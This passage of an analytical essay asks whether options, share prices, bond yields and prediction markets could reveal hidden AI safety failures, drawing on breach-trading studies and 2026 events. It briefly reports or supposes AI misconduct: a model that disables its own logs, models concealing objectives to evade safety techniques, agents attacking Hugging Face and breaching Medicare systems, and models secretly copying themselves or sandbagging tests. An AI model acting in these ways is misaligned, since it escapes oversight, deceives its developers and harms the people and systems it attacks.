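Companies that suffer breaches might always attract more puts, so Mitts and Talley also compared each company with its own past. They measured the change from a baseline period, 16 to 8 months before the announcement, to the final 8 months. Open interest rose about 30% to 38% more at the breached companies than at the controls. Volume also rose relative to the controls, but mostly, it seems, because trading in the controls' options declined, and knowledge of a breach can't easily explain that decline. They chose the eight-month dividing line partly because their charts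 showed the two groups separating around then. That makes a difference easier to find, but other dividing lines gave results in the same direction.

Piccotti and Wang (2019), in *Informed Trading Surrounding Data Breaches in Options Markets*, found two patterns of informed trading, one beginning about nine months before a breach was announced and the other about three. Open interest and volume in puts rose, as did the ratio of puts to calls (options that gain value when a share rises). The spread between the prices at which dealers buy and sell narrowed. Dealers usually widen it when they suspect that customers know something they don't, so they probably hadn't noticed the informed trading.

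Petrova (2021), in *First the Cyberattack Hits. Then the Insider Trading*, describes similar results from research with the finance professor Andy Naranjo on breaches from 2005 to 2018. They found that informed trading declined after October 2009, when public interest in cybersecurity jumped. The three pairs of researchers presumably studied many of the same breaches, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if their samples were independent.

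This does not show that an outsider could have used the options market as a warning of a breach. The average open interest in Mitts and Talley's data corresponds to only about 100 contracts, so a few buyers could double it. Open interest in puts also doubles for ordinary reasons, such as a coming earnings report. Suppose that 10 companies out of 2,000 are about to announce a breach, and that open interest in puts has doubled at half of them and at a tenth of the rest. An observer would see a doubling at 204 companies, only five of which were about to announce a breach.

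### Who bought the puts

The buyers may not have worked for the companies. Mitts and Talley say their results are consistent with trading by hackers, people they tipped off, or employees. They cite research showing that hackers exploit a weakness for an average of ten months before the company discovers it. The earlier of Piccotti and Wang's two patterns might therefore come from hackers, and the later one from people who learned of the breach while the company was investigating it. This is a guess, because options data don't identify the buyers.

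Petrova found that informed trading was more common at companies with weak compliance controls, which gives some reason to suspect insiders. The credit bureau Equifax took more than a month to disclose a breach affecting up to 143 million people, and insiders traded before the disclosure.

If the buyers were mostly hackers, these studies are weak evidence on whether employees' private worries reach the market. They would also be evidence of a danger, since a hacker who can profit from a falling share price has an extra reason to break in. Mitts and Talley think this incentive makes hackers' trading worse than ordinary informed trading, in which the trader finds bad news but doesn't cause it.

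Ordinary employees sometimes trade on what they know at work, at least in Finland. Vacca (2026), in *Insider trading with options*, found that some bought options on their employers' shares, and that the shares then earned excess returns of about 0.6% a week. The association was strongest just before earnings announcements. Unlike Thiokol's engineers, staff who trade before an earnings report know roughly when the news will come out.

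### Short sellers and false accounts

Short sellers often act even earlier when a company has published false accounts. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied short interest, the number of shares sold short and not yet bought back. Short interest rose steadily above its normal level over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and it rose more when the misconduct was severe. Misconduct tended to be discovered faster when there was more short selling, which also kept the share price from rising as far on the false earnings.

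Karpoff and Lou's result is probably the most encouraging for anyone hoping that markets can expose what companies hide. But short sellers don't need a source inside the company to spot false accounts, because the company publishes the figures and a careful reader may notice that reported profits don't match the cash coming in. An AI developer may keep the results of a failed safety test entirely internal, which would leave outsiders with nothing to examine.

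### A past event and a latent defect

When someone trades on a data breach or false accounts, the damaging event has already happened, and the trader is only waiting for the public to find out. State laws often require a company to notify people whose data it has lost. A latent defect, by contrast, may never hurt anyone. If a seal is weak in the cold, the weather may stay warm, and if software is badly designed, the company may quietly fix it. A trader who bet on disaster would then lose money despite having been right about the danger.

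The put option from earlier in this account shows how much the difference matters. It costs $3 and pays $15 if the share drops from $80 to $60 within three months. Suppose $3 is a fair price on public information alone. A trader who knows of a hidden event, with a probability p of bringing the share down to $60 in that time, can expect to gain

15p + 3(1 − p) − 3 = 12p dollars

Someone who knows that hackers have stolen the company's data, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the news will come out and have this effect, expects to gain $9.60 on a $3 stake. Someone who knows of a defect with a 5% chance of causing such an accident expects to gain 60 cents, and the dealer's margin might well take all of that. Nineteen times out of 20 there will be no accident, and the trader will have to decide whether to buy another option for the next three months.

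The same difference affects how far the price moves. Traders who learn of a breach that will almost certainly come out should mark the share down by nearly the full loss it would cause, but for a defect with a 5% chance of causing harm, they should take off only a twentieth of the loss. Even in a perfectly informed market, a latent defect would lower the price only slightly until it caused an accident.

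The AI model that switches off its logs has already failed its test, but shareholders may lose nothing from the failure itself. They would lose money if the model caused harm after its release, which it might not. The failed test is therefore much more like the flaw in Thiokol's seals than like a stolen database. A developer that had already lost control of a model and was hiding the fact would be more like a company with a breach to announce. New York's deadline for reporting serious incidents would then leave insiders 72 hours to trade, whereas hackers and employees seem to have had months before some breach announcements.

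If developers had to publish every failed test when they released a model, news of a hidden defect would have a known publication date. The testing team would know three weeks ahead that damaging results were coming out, and would have a reason to trade. Their trades would give the public at most three weeks' notice of results that were about to be published in full.

### A short seller who didn't wait

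A trader can also profit from a hidden defect by announcing it. In 2016 the cybersecurity start-up MedSec told Muddy Waters, a hedge fund that specialises in short selling, that it had found a serious flaw in the software of St. Jude Medical's pacemakers. Muddy Waters built up a large short position and only then told the public about the flaw, according to Mitts and Talley. St. Jude's shares immediately fell about 8%.

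Muddy Waters could profit without waiting for a patient to be harmed, because its announcement of the flaw moved the share price. Patients and doctors learned of the flaw from what the fund published, and they could learn little more from the falling share price. The profit from the trade paid for finding the flaw and publicizing it.

The same approach could work for AI systems that are already on sale. A security firm could test a released model, find that it disables its logs, and take the evidence to a short seller. Anthropic is the most obvious target, since its shares trade publicly and AI is most of its business. If only the developer's staff can use a model, the firm would need an employee to hand over the evidence. The short seller would have a financial reason to exaggerate, so others would need to be able to repeat the test.

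### Cases that people remember

Nearly all of this evidence comes from failures that became public. Few people would remember how Thiokol's shares moved if the shuttle had landed safely, or if Martin Marietta's shares had fallen furthest and the commission had then blamed the seals in Thiokol's boosters. A random guess among four companies is right a quarter of the time, so many accidents should produce a few striking successes by chance. Maloney and Mulherin cite an earlier study of airline crashes in which traders also seemed good at detecting fault, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

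Thiokol's shares did not move before the Challenger accident, but that may not be typical either. Maloney and Mulherin found Challenger a good case to study partly because no leak had affected the price beforehand, which let them time the market's reaction exactly. An accident preceded by heavy selling would have been less suitable for their study.

The breach studies have the opposite problem. They include only breaches that somebody eventually announced, and Petrova notes that companies have wide discretion over when to disclose one. If a company never disclosed a breach, anyone who bought puts on its shares because of the breach probably lost money, and the researchers never saw the case. Betting on a hidden breach may therefore be less profitable on average than it was in the announced cases.

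A fairer test would begin with a list of defects that companies had found internally, including those that never hurt anyone, and check whether the share price fell after each discovery. It would also count price falls that were not followed by an accident. The records of a body like Boeing's Safety Review Board would be a good starting point, but outsiders usually see such records only after a disaster.

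## Whether a safety failure would cost shareholders enough to show in the price

A share price reflects what investors expect a company's owners to gain or lose. Harm to anyone else affects the price only if it would lose the company money, so the price may barely move even when investors know about a serious danger.

Suppose a share would be worth $100 if there were no chance of an accident, and an accident would reduce that by $12. Outsiders put the chance at 2%, so the share trades at $100 − 0.02 × $12 = $99.76. The developer's testing team has found a problem that raises the chance to 12%. If investors knew this, the share would trade at $100 − 0.12 × $12 = $98.56. Disclosing the problem would therefore lower the share price by $1.20, or about 1.2%.

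If an accident would destroy 12% of a company's value, a rise in its probability from 2% to 12% would lower the share price by about 1.2%. Many shares move by more than that on an ordinary day. For the same increase in risk to move a share as volatile as Morton Thiokol's by two standard deviations of its daily returns, the accident would have to destroy about 37% of the company's value.

### Harm that never reaches the accounts

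An accident that did $10 billion of damage to other people's property would be ten times SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. If Anthropic caused it and paid for all the damage, the company would lose 0.9% of its value at the offering price. Raising the risk of such an accident by ten percentage points would then lower the price of an $83 share by about 7 cents. If the victims couldn't sue, or couldn't prove that a model was at fault, the price might not move at all. But shareholders could lose far more than the damages if customers left or a government stopped the company from selling its models.

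Companies' filings give some idea of which harms reach shareholders, because US rules require listed companies to disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these disclosures with 1,901 AI incidents, using AI models to sort both into 24 types of risk and checking samples by hand. For half of the incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next report.

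Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system made errors, broke down or came under attack, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings disclosed the type of risk behind the chatbot's message, but no risk resembling the harm to the news outlets.

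Legal liability probably explains part of this gap. When criminals run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, the victims lose money, but US law largely protects the platform from liability. In 42% of incidents involving fraud and manipulation, companies never disclosed the relevant risk.

Disclosure is only a rough guide to cost, and Allmendinger and colleagues can't tell whether an undisclosed incident cost the company nothing. Companies have also started to disclose more. The share of incidents without a matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

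A large company can absorb a loss that would hurt a smaller one. A $30 billion loss would be 2.7% of Anthropic's value at its offering price, but 1% of the value of a company worth $3 trillion. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72, although their AI systems had injured workers or failed users. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in companies of that size.

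Fines could make a developer's share price reflect more of the harm from a safety failure. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited uses of AI. But fines would have this effect only if investors expected regulators to discover the harm and punish it. The price would still not reflect dangers that regulators are unlikely to catch, and those are the dangers for which a warning would be most useful.

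### When the damage exceeds the company

Shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares. If an accident would bankrupt a developer, a rise of ten percentage points in its probability should lower the share price by about 10%, which people would probably notice. Share prices may therefore be most informative about accidents just large enough to ruin the company. Above that size, the price doesn't reflect the scale of the danger, because it would fall by the same 10% whether the accident did $2 trillion of damage or $50 trillion.

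Insurance has a similar limit. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer that caps its payout at $1 billion has no reason to charge more for an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage than for an equally likely one that would do $1 billion.

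An investor who feared human extinction would gain nothing by selling Anthropic's shares for cash or buying put options, because nobody would be alive to use the money. The sensible response might be to save less and spend more now.

### Interest rates as a warning of extinction

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) could show whether markets expect AI to transform the world. People who expect extinction, or expect to be much richer in 20 years, have less reason to save today. Either expectation would raise rates if enough people held it, because borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract money.

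A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, can include both effects:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ = 1%, δ = 0, γ = 1 and g = 1.5%, the interest rate is 2.5%. A 2% annual chance of extinction would raise the rate to 4.5%, as would a two-percentage-point increase in expected growth.

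Chow and colleagues found that countries' real interest rates tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. In an earlier forum post, they noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that period or markets were badly wrong.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI led to new medicines, for example, people might save more to buy them. People might also respond weakly to the threat of extinction, because someone who sees a 10% chance of it still needs a pension in the other 90% of cases.

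*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found that US government bond yields fell around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and they stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the decline came around the 17 releases that coincided with forecasters on the website Metaculus bringing forward their predictions for general AI. In simple theory, yields should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

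In a simple model, the average release would have lowered either the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points or expected growth by about half that. The extreme outcome could be either extinction or an end to scarcity. An earlier version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), calls these "doom" and "bliss" and shows that asset prices in the model can't be used to tell them apart, because money stops mattering after either one.

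A change in the odds of doom or bliss can't be the whole explanation. It should move the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity by the same proportion, since neither would be worth anything after either outcome. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the ratio between the two prices shifted at longer maturities.

Bond yields could also fall for other reasons. AI may enrich people who save a lot, which would increase demand for safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that AI-driven growth could improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) makes the pattern harder to explain, because it finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

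Long-term government bond yields were rising in 2026, which a Reuters columnist attributed partly to AI investment and the prospect of higher productivity, but also to oil-fuelled inflation. Even if economists settled what moves these yields, they would be a poor way to reveal a hidden safety concern. An engineer who knew of one would have to move one of the world's largest markets, and nobody could tell from the change in yields which developer had the problem.

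### When danger is good for the shares

Secret evidence of a danger to the public can be good news for shareholders. Suppose a test shows that a new model can find software flaws that no earlier model could. Customers will pay for that ability, which adds 3% to the developer's value. Criminals might also use it, which raises the chance of an accident by ten percentage points and takes off 1.2%, as in the first example. The shares should rise by 1.8% overall, so an engineer who wanted to profit from the test result would buy them, and the higher price would reassure anyone watching it for signs of danger.

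Lithium Corp.'s shares likewise reached a new high after the Castle Bravo accident.

Some evidence suggests that investors treat more capable AI as good news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that companies whose shares tend to move with AI stocks earned higher returns than companies whose shares don't, and that the gap was larger around major model releases. However, Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic movement around releases in the S&P 500 or in the shares of Nvidia, which makes AI chips.

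Frightening news about AI could also lead people to buy shares in the companies that make it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which investors buy these shares as insurance against a future in which AI takes away their income. The argument is theoretical, and AI agents wrote all of the paper except its preface.

Chow and colleagues consider the overall effect on shares ambiguous. Expecting extinction would make shares less valuable, while expecting a boom would raise both expected profits and interest rates, and higher rates make future profits worth less today.

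### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus, made public on 26 October 2026, shows how much a company can disclose about danger without revealing a specific concern. Its risk section takes up 93 of 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). That section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

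Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company shared this concern. It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company might become less able to measure whether the models behave as intended.

Investors might respond to a general warning like this by guessing a 2% chance of a serious accident and paying slightly less for the shares. But the warning would be equally true whether last week's model had passed or failed its tests. To raise their estimate to, say, 12%, investors would need to know which model failed, what it did and whether the company still planned to release it.

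Companies rarely make their general warnings more specific, even after an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 845 incidents for which the company had disclosed that type of risk both before and after the incident. In 45% of cases the company left the relevant passage unchanged, and in another 44% it made changes that added nothing about the risk. Meta, for instance, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already led to an incident.

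Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is roughly what one would expect, since a prospectus is written to inform investors.

Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could hurt its business, even if its own models weren't responsible. An OpenAI engineer who knew of a danger there could therefore trade on it by betting against Anthropic's shares, even though OpenAI is private. But customers might leave OpenAI for Anthropic after an accident, in which case Anthropic's shares could rise and the engineer would lose money.

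### How shares moved on AI news in 2026

When OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares. Investors could react only by trading shares in companies such as Microsoft and SoftBank. SoftBank's shares fell very steeply on 17 July, but a fall in the same month is not evidence that the attack caused it. An event study would need to compare share price movements with the exact time of the disclosure.

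The reaction to calls for slower AI development was much clearer. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea that weekend. On Monday, AI shares fell worldwide, and SoftBank dropped by as much as 13% (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*). Bloomberg reported the same day that SoftBank had borrowed another $11.87bn for OpenAI, so worries about its debts may have contributed to its fall.

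Slower development could make the public safer, but it would probably reduce or delay the profits investors expected, so it would have been wrong to read Monday's falling prices as a measure of danger. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounts that a few days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned and warned that AI developers were "gambling with our lives". SoftBank's shares didn't fall as steeply that week as they did on the following Monday, although a warning from Anthropic was only indirectly relevant to SoftBank, which had invested in OpenAI.

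Microsoft's shares were down 3.1% at midday on 4 December after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled at about $50 billion, nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter. But International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (2026) notes that the Nasdaq index fell about 2% that day. If Microsoft normally moves in line with the index, only about one percentage point of its fall was unusual. That may understate the report's effect, since the report could also have lowered other technology shares.

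OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months, so some of its staff presumably knew before the newspaper did. If anyone traded on that knowledge, the share price evidently still didn't fully reflect it when the report came out. A hidden safety concern would usually matter less to Microsoft's shareholders than a revenue shortfall.

Event studies of AI incidents are scarce. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) examines five US financial companies and reports an average loss of 21% beyond their shares' normal movements. A loss that large would be easy to see in a share price, but five companies are too few to generalize from. Companies that had AI incidents also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than those that didn't, so other troubles may explain some of the loss.

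Jiang and three co-authors, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices reacted less to incidents whose AI risks the company had already disclosed. We would expect this if investors had already allowed for those risks. It doesn't show that the price moved before an incident because someone inside the company knew about it.

### The Medicare breach as a test

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. Researchers can use that delay to test whether private knowledge of an AI incident reached the market. The breach had already happened, whereas a defect may never cause an accident.

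A researcher would first need to establish when OpenAI's staff discovered the breach, which might have been later than June, and when the public heard about it. The researcher would then check whether Microsoft's or SoftBank's shares moved unusually on the news. If they didn't, investors probably didn't think the breach would cost those companies much. Insiders would then have had little reason to expect a profit from selling early, so a lack of earlier movement would be weak evidence about whether they trade on what they know.

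If the shares did react, the researcher could look for unusual trading during the months of silence. The price alone would be a weak test. Daily returns with a standard deviation of 1.5% imply a standard deviation of about 12% over 60 trading days, which would hide the effect of one breach at a company that Microsoft or SoftBank only partly owns. September's AI sell-off would make the effect even harder to detect. A better test would compare trading in the shares' put options with trading in put options on similar companies, as Mitts and Talley did for data breaches, and concentrate on the days just after OpenAI's staff found out.

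It isn't clear whether anyone has run this test. Allmendinger and colleagues leave linking AI incidents to share returns for future research, so their data don't yet show whether any related price moved between June and September.

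## Whether anyone would trade a public contract on AI safety

An event contract, unlike a share, can pay out on harm that costs shareholders nothing. But someone has to write the contract in advance, and enough people have to want to trade it.

### Bets on OpenAI's launches

People who work for AI developers seem to trade event contracts. Early in 2026 OpenAI fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a Wired report summarized in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Wired also cited the data firm Unusual Whales, which had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts.

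Polymarket's trades appear on a public blockchain, so anyone can see what each account, or wallet, bought and when, but not who owns it. Bloomberg Law's *Race to Unmask Insider Bets in Prediction Markets Is Heating Up* (2026) reports that Unusual Whales launched a tool to search these records for unusual activity. A wallet looks suspicious if it has no history and places a large bet shortly before an announcement. In October 2025, 13 such wallets bet a total of $309,486 on when OpenAI would launch its web browser. All 13 had been opened within 40 hours of the launch.

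This pattern doesn't prove that the owners worked for OpenAI. Outsiders had expected a browser for months, and Polymarket had already run a contract on whether OpenAI would launch one by the end of August. Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* describes a new wallet that bet $40,000 on an October launch and made $7,000. Its owner must have paid about 85 cents a contract, so other traders already thought the launch very likely. Still, luck is an unlikely explanation for 13 new wallets betting on the right date within two days of the launch.

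The flagged bets were about products, including when OpenAI would release GPT-5 and Sora, its video generator. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) adds that one wallet made more than $16,000 from a bet on Sam Altman's return after the board removed him in November 2023. In December 2025, four accounts made over $13,000 in total by betting that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. Hively's *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that even the Google employee whom US authorities charged in June 2026 over $1 million of Polymarket winnings had allegedly used search data.

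Insiders may trade on more serious secrets when there is a contract for them. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* examined long-shot bets on military events (at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less). More than half of them won, although their prices implied that at most about a third would. Professional traders appeared to copy the traders most likely to be insiders. If there were a contract on an AI accident and professionals were watching it, an engineer who bought a few thousand dollars' worth might therefore move the price more than a trade of that size normally would.

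### The safety contracts that exist

People trade tens of billions of dollars a month on Kalshi and Polymarket (Parisi, 2026, *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*), but very little of that money goes to contracts on AI safety.

| Contract | Where | Price | Amount traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major developer pauses AI research for safety reasons before 2027 | Kalshi | 10% (June 2026) | $5,019 or $27,258, depending on the count |
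| A law regulating AI passes by the end of 2026 | Kalshi | 17% (June 2026) | $7,100 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a pause in large training runs before 2026 | Manifold, copied from Metaculus | 4% (early 2025) | About 14,000 in play money, from 59 traders |
| "The first real AI safety incident" happens in 2025 | Manifold | 48% (spring 2025) | 1,323 in play money, from 14 traders |
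| Anthropic's value when it goes public | Polymarket | Several ranges | $319,365 |
| Which company has the best AI model at the end of June 2026 | Polymarket | Anthropic, 94.7% | $16.1 million |

Kalshi's research-pause contract is the closest thing to a real-money market on AI safety. It opened in December 2024, and a February 2026 copy of its page in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* shows a volume of $27,258. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) gives a total of $5,019 in June, including $4 from the previous 24 hours. The totals may differ because the first counts contracts and the second counts the money paid for them. By either measure, the contract on the best AI model attracted hundreds of times as much trading, according to Blockchain News' *Trump eases Anthropic security fears as Polymarket odds slip to 94.7%*.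 Some of that volume may be fake, but surely not enough to account for the difference.

Vague wording only partly explains why these contracts trade so little. The contract on AI regulation has a clear rule and a neutral source, the Library of Congress. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* grades its wording an A, compared with a B for the research-pause contract, yet people had traded only $31 of it in the previous day. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* shows that a contract on a single AI company can attract more trading when investors care about the answer.

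Metaculus forecasters submit probabilities without staking money, so the site is not a market. Manifold users trade copies of Metaculus questions, such as *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, but they use play money. An insider can gain only a reputation on either site.

Interest in pauses grew after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026. On 10 October, Polymarket put the chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month at 40% (24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026)). Because the call was public, traders could bet on a pause without inside information. A high price is hard to interpret because it might mean that a developer's models are dangerous or that the developer is unusually careful, and a developer that hid a failed test and kept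 training would not trigger the contract.

Contracts on launch dates share that weakness, but they react to safety news. In July, traders gave OpenAI's next model, Astra, up to a 78% chance of appearing by the end of September. On 7 August OpenAI said it had slowed the release because it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. By 19 August the price was about 72%, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世* (2026). Anyone at OpenAI who had known in July that a safety problem would delay Astra could have sold the launch contract without waiting for a safety contract.

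With the model that switches off its logs, however, the manager keeps the release date. An engineer who knew about both the failed test and the manager's decision would, if anything, buy the launch contract. Launch contracts can therefore reveal only the safety problems that a developer intends to fix.

### Writing the question

A good event contract covers a publicly visible event, sets a deadline, and names a neutral source for deciding whether the event happened. Struct reproduces Polymarket's rules for the August browser contract, which required the browser to be available to the public in at least one country by 11:59 p.m. on 31 August 2025. A closed test didn't count. An announcement from OpenAI would normally settle the matter. OpenAI isn't neutral about its products, but that did no harm here because a company launching a browser wants people to know about it.

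A hidden safety concern isn't tied to a public event or date, and no one outside the company has seen it. Whoever writes the contract must therefore ask about something that tends to follow from the concern, such as an accident or a pause.

One Manifold contract, *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*, took its question from Forbes columnist Rob Toews's predictions for 2025, and its creator promised to accept whatever Toews later decided. Toews suggested that a model might secretly copy itself to another server, or deliberately do badly on a test to avoid stricter scrutiny. He expected the developer to catch the problem before it hurt anyone. One trader said they would gladly have bet the price down to 20% if the criteria had been stricter and someone else were judging. Another user replied that a Tesla driving itself into a truck might already count. The price of 48% therefore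 reflected guesses about Toews's judgement as well as about AI.

The research-pause contract has more formal rules, but they leave almost as much room for argument. Under Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, the contract pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses "development or training on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. On the contract's page, a trader called the question "so weird", since companies routinely delay models over safety concerns. It can also be hard to tell whether a delay counts. On 14 August, a 商傳媒 headline said that OpenAI had paused development of its Astra model, which would count under Kalshi's terms. Five days later, the outlet reported that OpenAI had slowed the model's release, which wouldn't.

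The four developers are also official sources for the contract, along with The New York Times. A developer that stopped training because of a dangerous result could say it was fixing a technical fault, and a reporter might have no way to check.

Two prediction exchanges have disagreed about the outcome of a televised event, so they will struggle to agree on whether a model "deceived" its operators. The rapper Cardi B danced during the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, but viewers couldn't tell whether she was singing. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi, where people had bet more than $47.3 million on who would perform, called the result ambiguous and settled at the last price, 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no. Polymarket decided that she had performed.

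An exchange may also refuse to list a contract on an event that someone could cause. In July 2026, Kalshi shelved contracts on airport-wide flight cancellations after critics warned that airport workers might cancel flights to win bets (Fortune, 2026), although the rules would have barred those workers from betting. A hacker or a disgruntled employee might likewise provoke an AI incident to win a bet.

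### Betting on a report that the law requires

Tying the contract to a legal duty would make it much less vague. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, SB 53 defines a critical safety incident and requires frontier developers to report one to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A contract could pay a dollar if a named developer files such a report before 1 July. Nobody would have to debate what counts as an incident, because officials would apply the law's definition.

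But traders couldn't see the reports. The text of SB 53, which CounselStack reproduces, exempts the reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. An exchange might use the summary to settle a contract on whether any developer had reported an incident. It couldn't settle a contract on whether Anthropic or OpenAI had reported one unless the company announced its own report or somebody leaked it.

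The definition also leaves out some near misses because legislators narrowed certain categories to incidents that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). According to the state official, the July attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the threshold, so someone who had foreseen the attack and bet on a report would have lost.

A developer that hides an incident would make the contract pay the wrong people. Strictly speaking, the contract is a bet that an incident will happen and that the developer will report it in time, so its fair price is

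price = chance of an incident × chance of a timely report if there is one

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a developer reports a safety incident. If a careful developer has a 10% chance of an incident and would report it nine times out of ten, its contract is worth 9 cents. If a secretive developer has a 30% chance of an incident but would report it only one time in five, its contract is worth 6 cents. The lower price makes the secretive developer look safer, even though it is three times as likely to have an incident.

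Insiders who traded on their knowledge of the secrecy would make this worse. An engineer who learned that managers had decided to report nothing could profit by selling the contract. The concealment would therefore lower the price and reassure anyone watching it.

Late disclosure causes a similar error. The Australian government learned of June's Medicare breach only in September. If a contract had asked whether an OpenAI agent would break into a government system by 31 July, the exchange would have paid the people who bet against it, even though the break-in had already happened. Under its terms for the research-pause contract, Kalshi ignores revisions made after the contract expires. Under the same rule, an admission in September wouldn't change a July result.

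An exchange could reduce this problem by asking about incidents that happen before 31 July but waiting another year to see whether any come to light. Traders would have to leave their money with the exchange for that extra year, and some incidents stay secret for longer.

### Why nobody takes the other side

Even if someone writes a clear contract on whether a model will cause an incident, an engineer who has seen a failed test and wants to buy it needs someone to sell it. A theorem proved by the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey in 1982 suggests that nobody would sell.

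Imagine that everyone agrees there is a 5% chance that the model has failed a secret test. If it has, the chance of an incident is 70%, and if it hasn't, the chance is 2%. To an outsider the contract is worth

0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × 2 = 5.4 cents

Only an engineer who has seen the model fail would buy the contract at 20 cents, because one who has seen it pass knows it is worth 2 cents. So an outsider who sells at that seemingly profitable price gives up something worth 70 cents. The same reasoning applies at any higher price below 70 cents, and at 70 cents the engineer has nothing to gain by buying. A sensible outsider therefore doesn't sell at all.

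Milgrom and Stokey showed that private information alone can't produce a trade if traders start from the same view of the odds, have no risks they want to pass to one another, and all know that the others are rational. Each trader would take the other's willingness to trade as a reason not to.

Real people break all three conditions. Some overrate their own judgement, and some bet for fun. People also disagree about AI even after reading the same news, which helps explain why they traded $16 million on which company had the best model. Others trade to reduce a risk. An insurer that covers AI accidents might buy incident contracts to offset its losses, and the seller couldn't tell whether the buyer was the insurer or a worried engineer. Few such people seem to have traded safety contracts so far.

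The exchange can reassure sellers by banning insiders. Kalshi bars employees of the research-pause contract's official sources from trading it, which rules out everyone at the four developers. It also bars anyone with material non-public information. Solflare's trading page for the same contract, *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, lists the same bans. The bans make outsiders less likely to lose money to better-informed traders, but if they work, the price can't reflect non-public information. An exchange that wants both many ordinary traders and insiders' information has to find someone else to bear the losses from trading against insiders.

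### What it costs to know

If prices already reflected all available information, nobody would have a reason to pay for research. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz concluded from this in 1980 that prices must stay inaccurate enough for traders to profit from the research that corrects them.

Their model makes this exact. Traders can pay c dollars to learn something about an asset's value, or pay nothing and look at the price. Let a measure how strongly they dislike risk. The market settles down when the two choices are equally attractive, which happens when

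(variance left after seeing only the price) / (variance left after doing the research) = e^(2ac)

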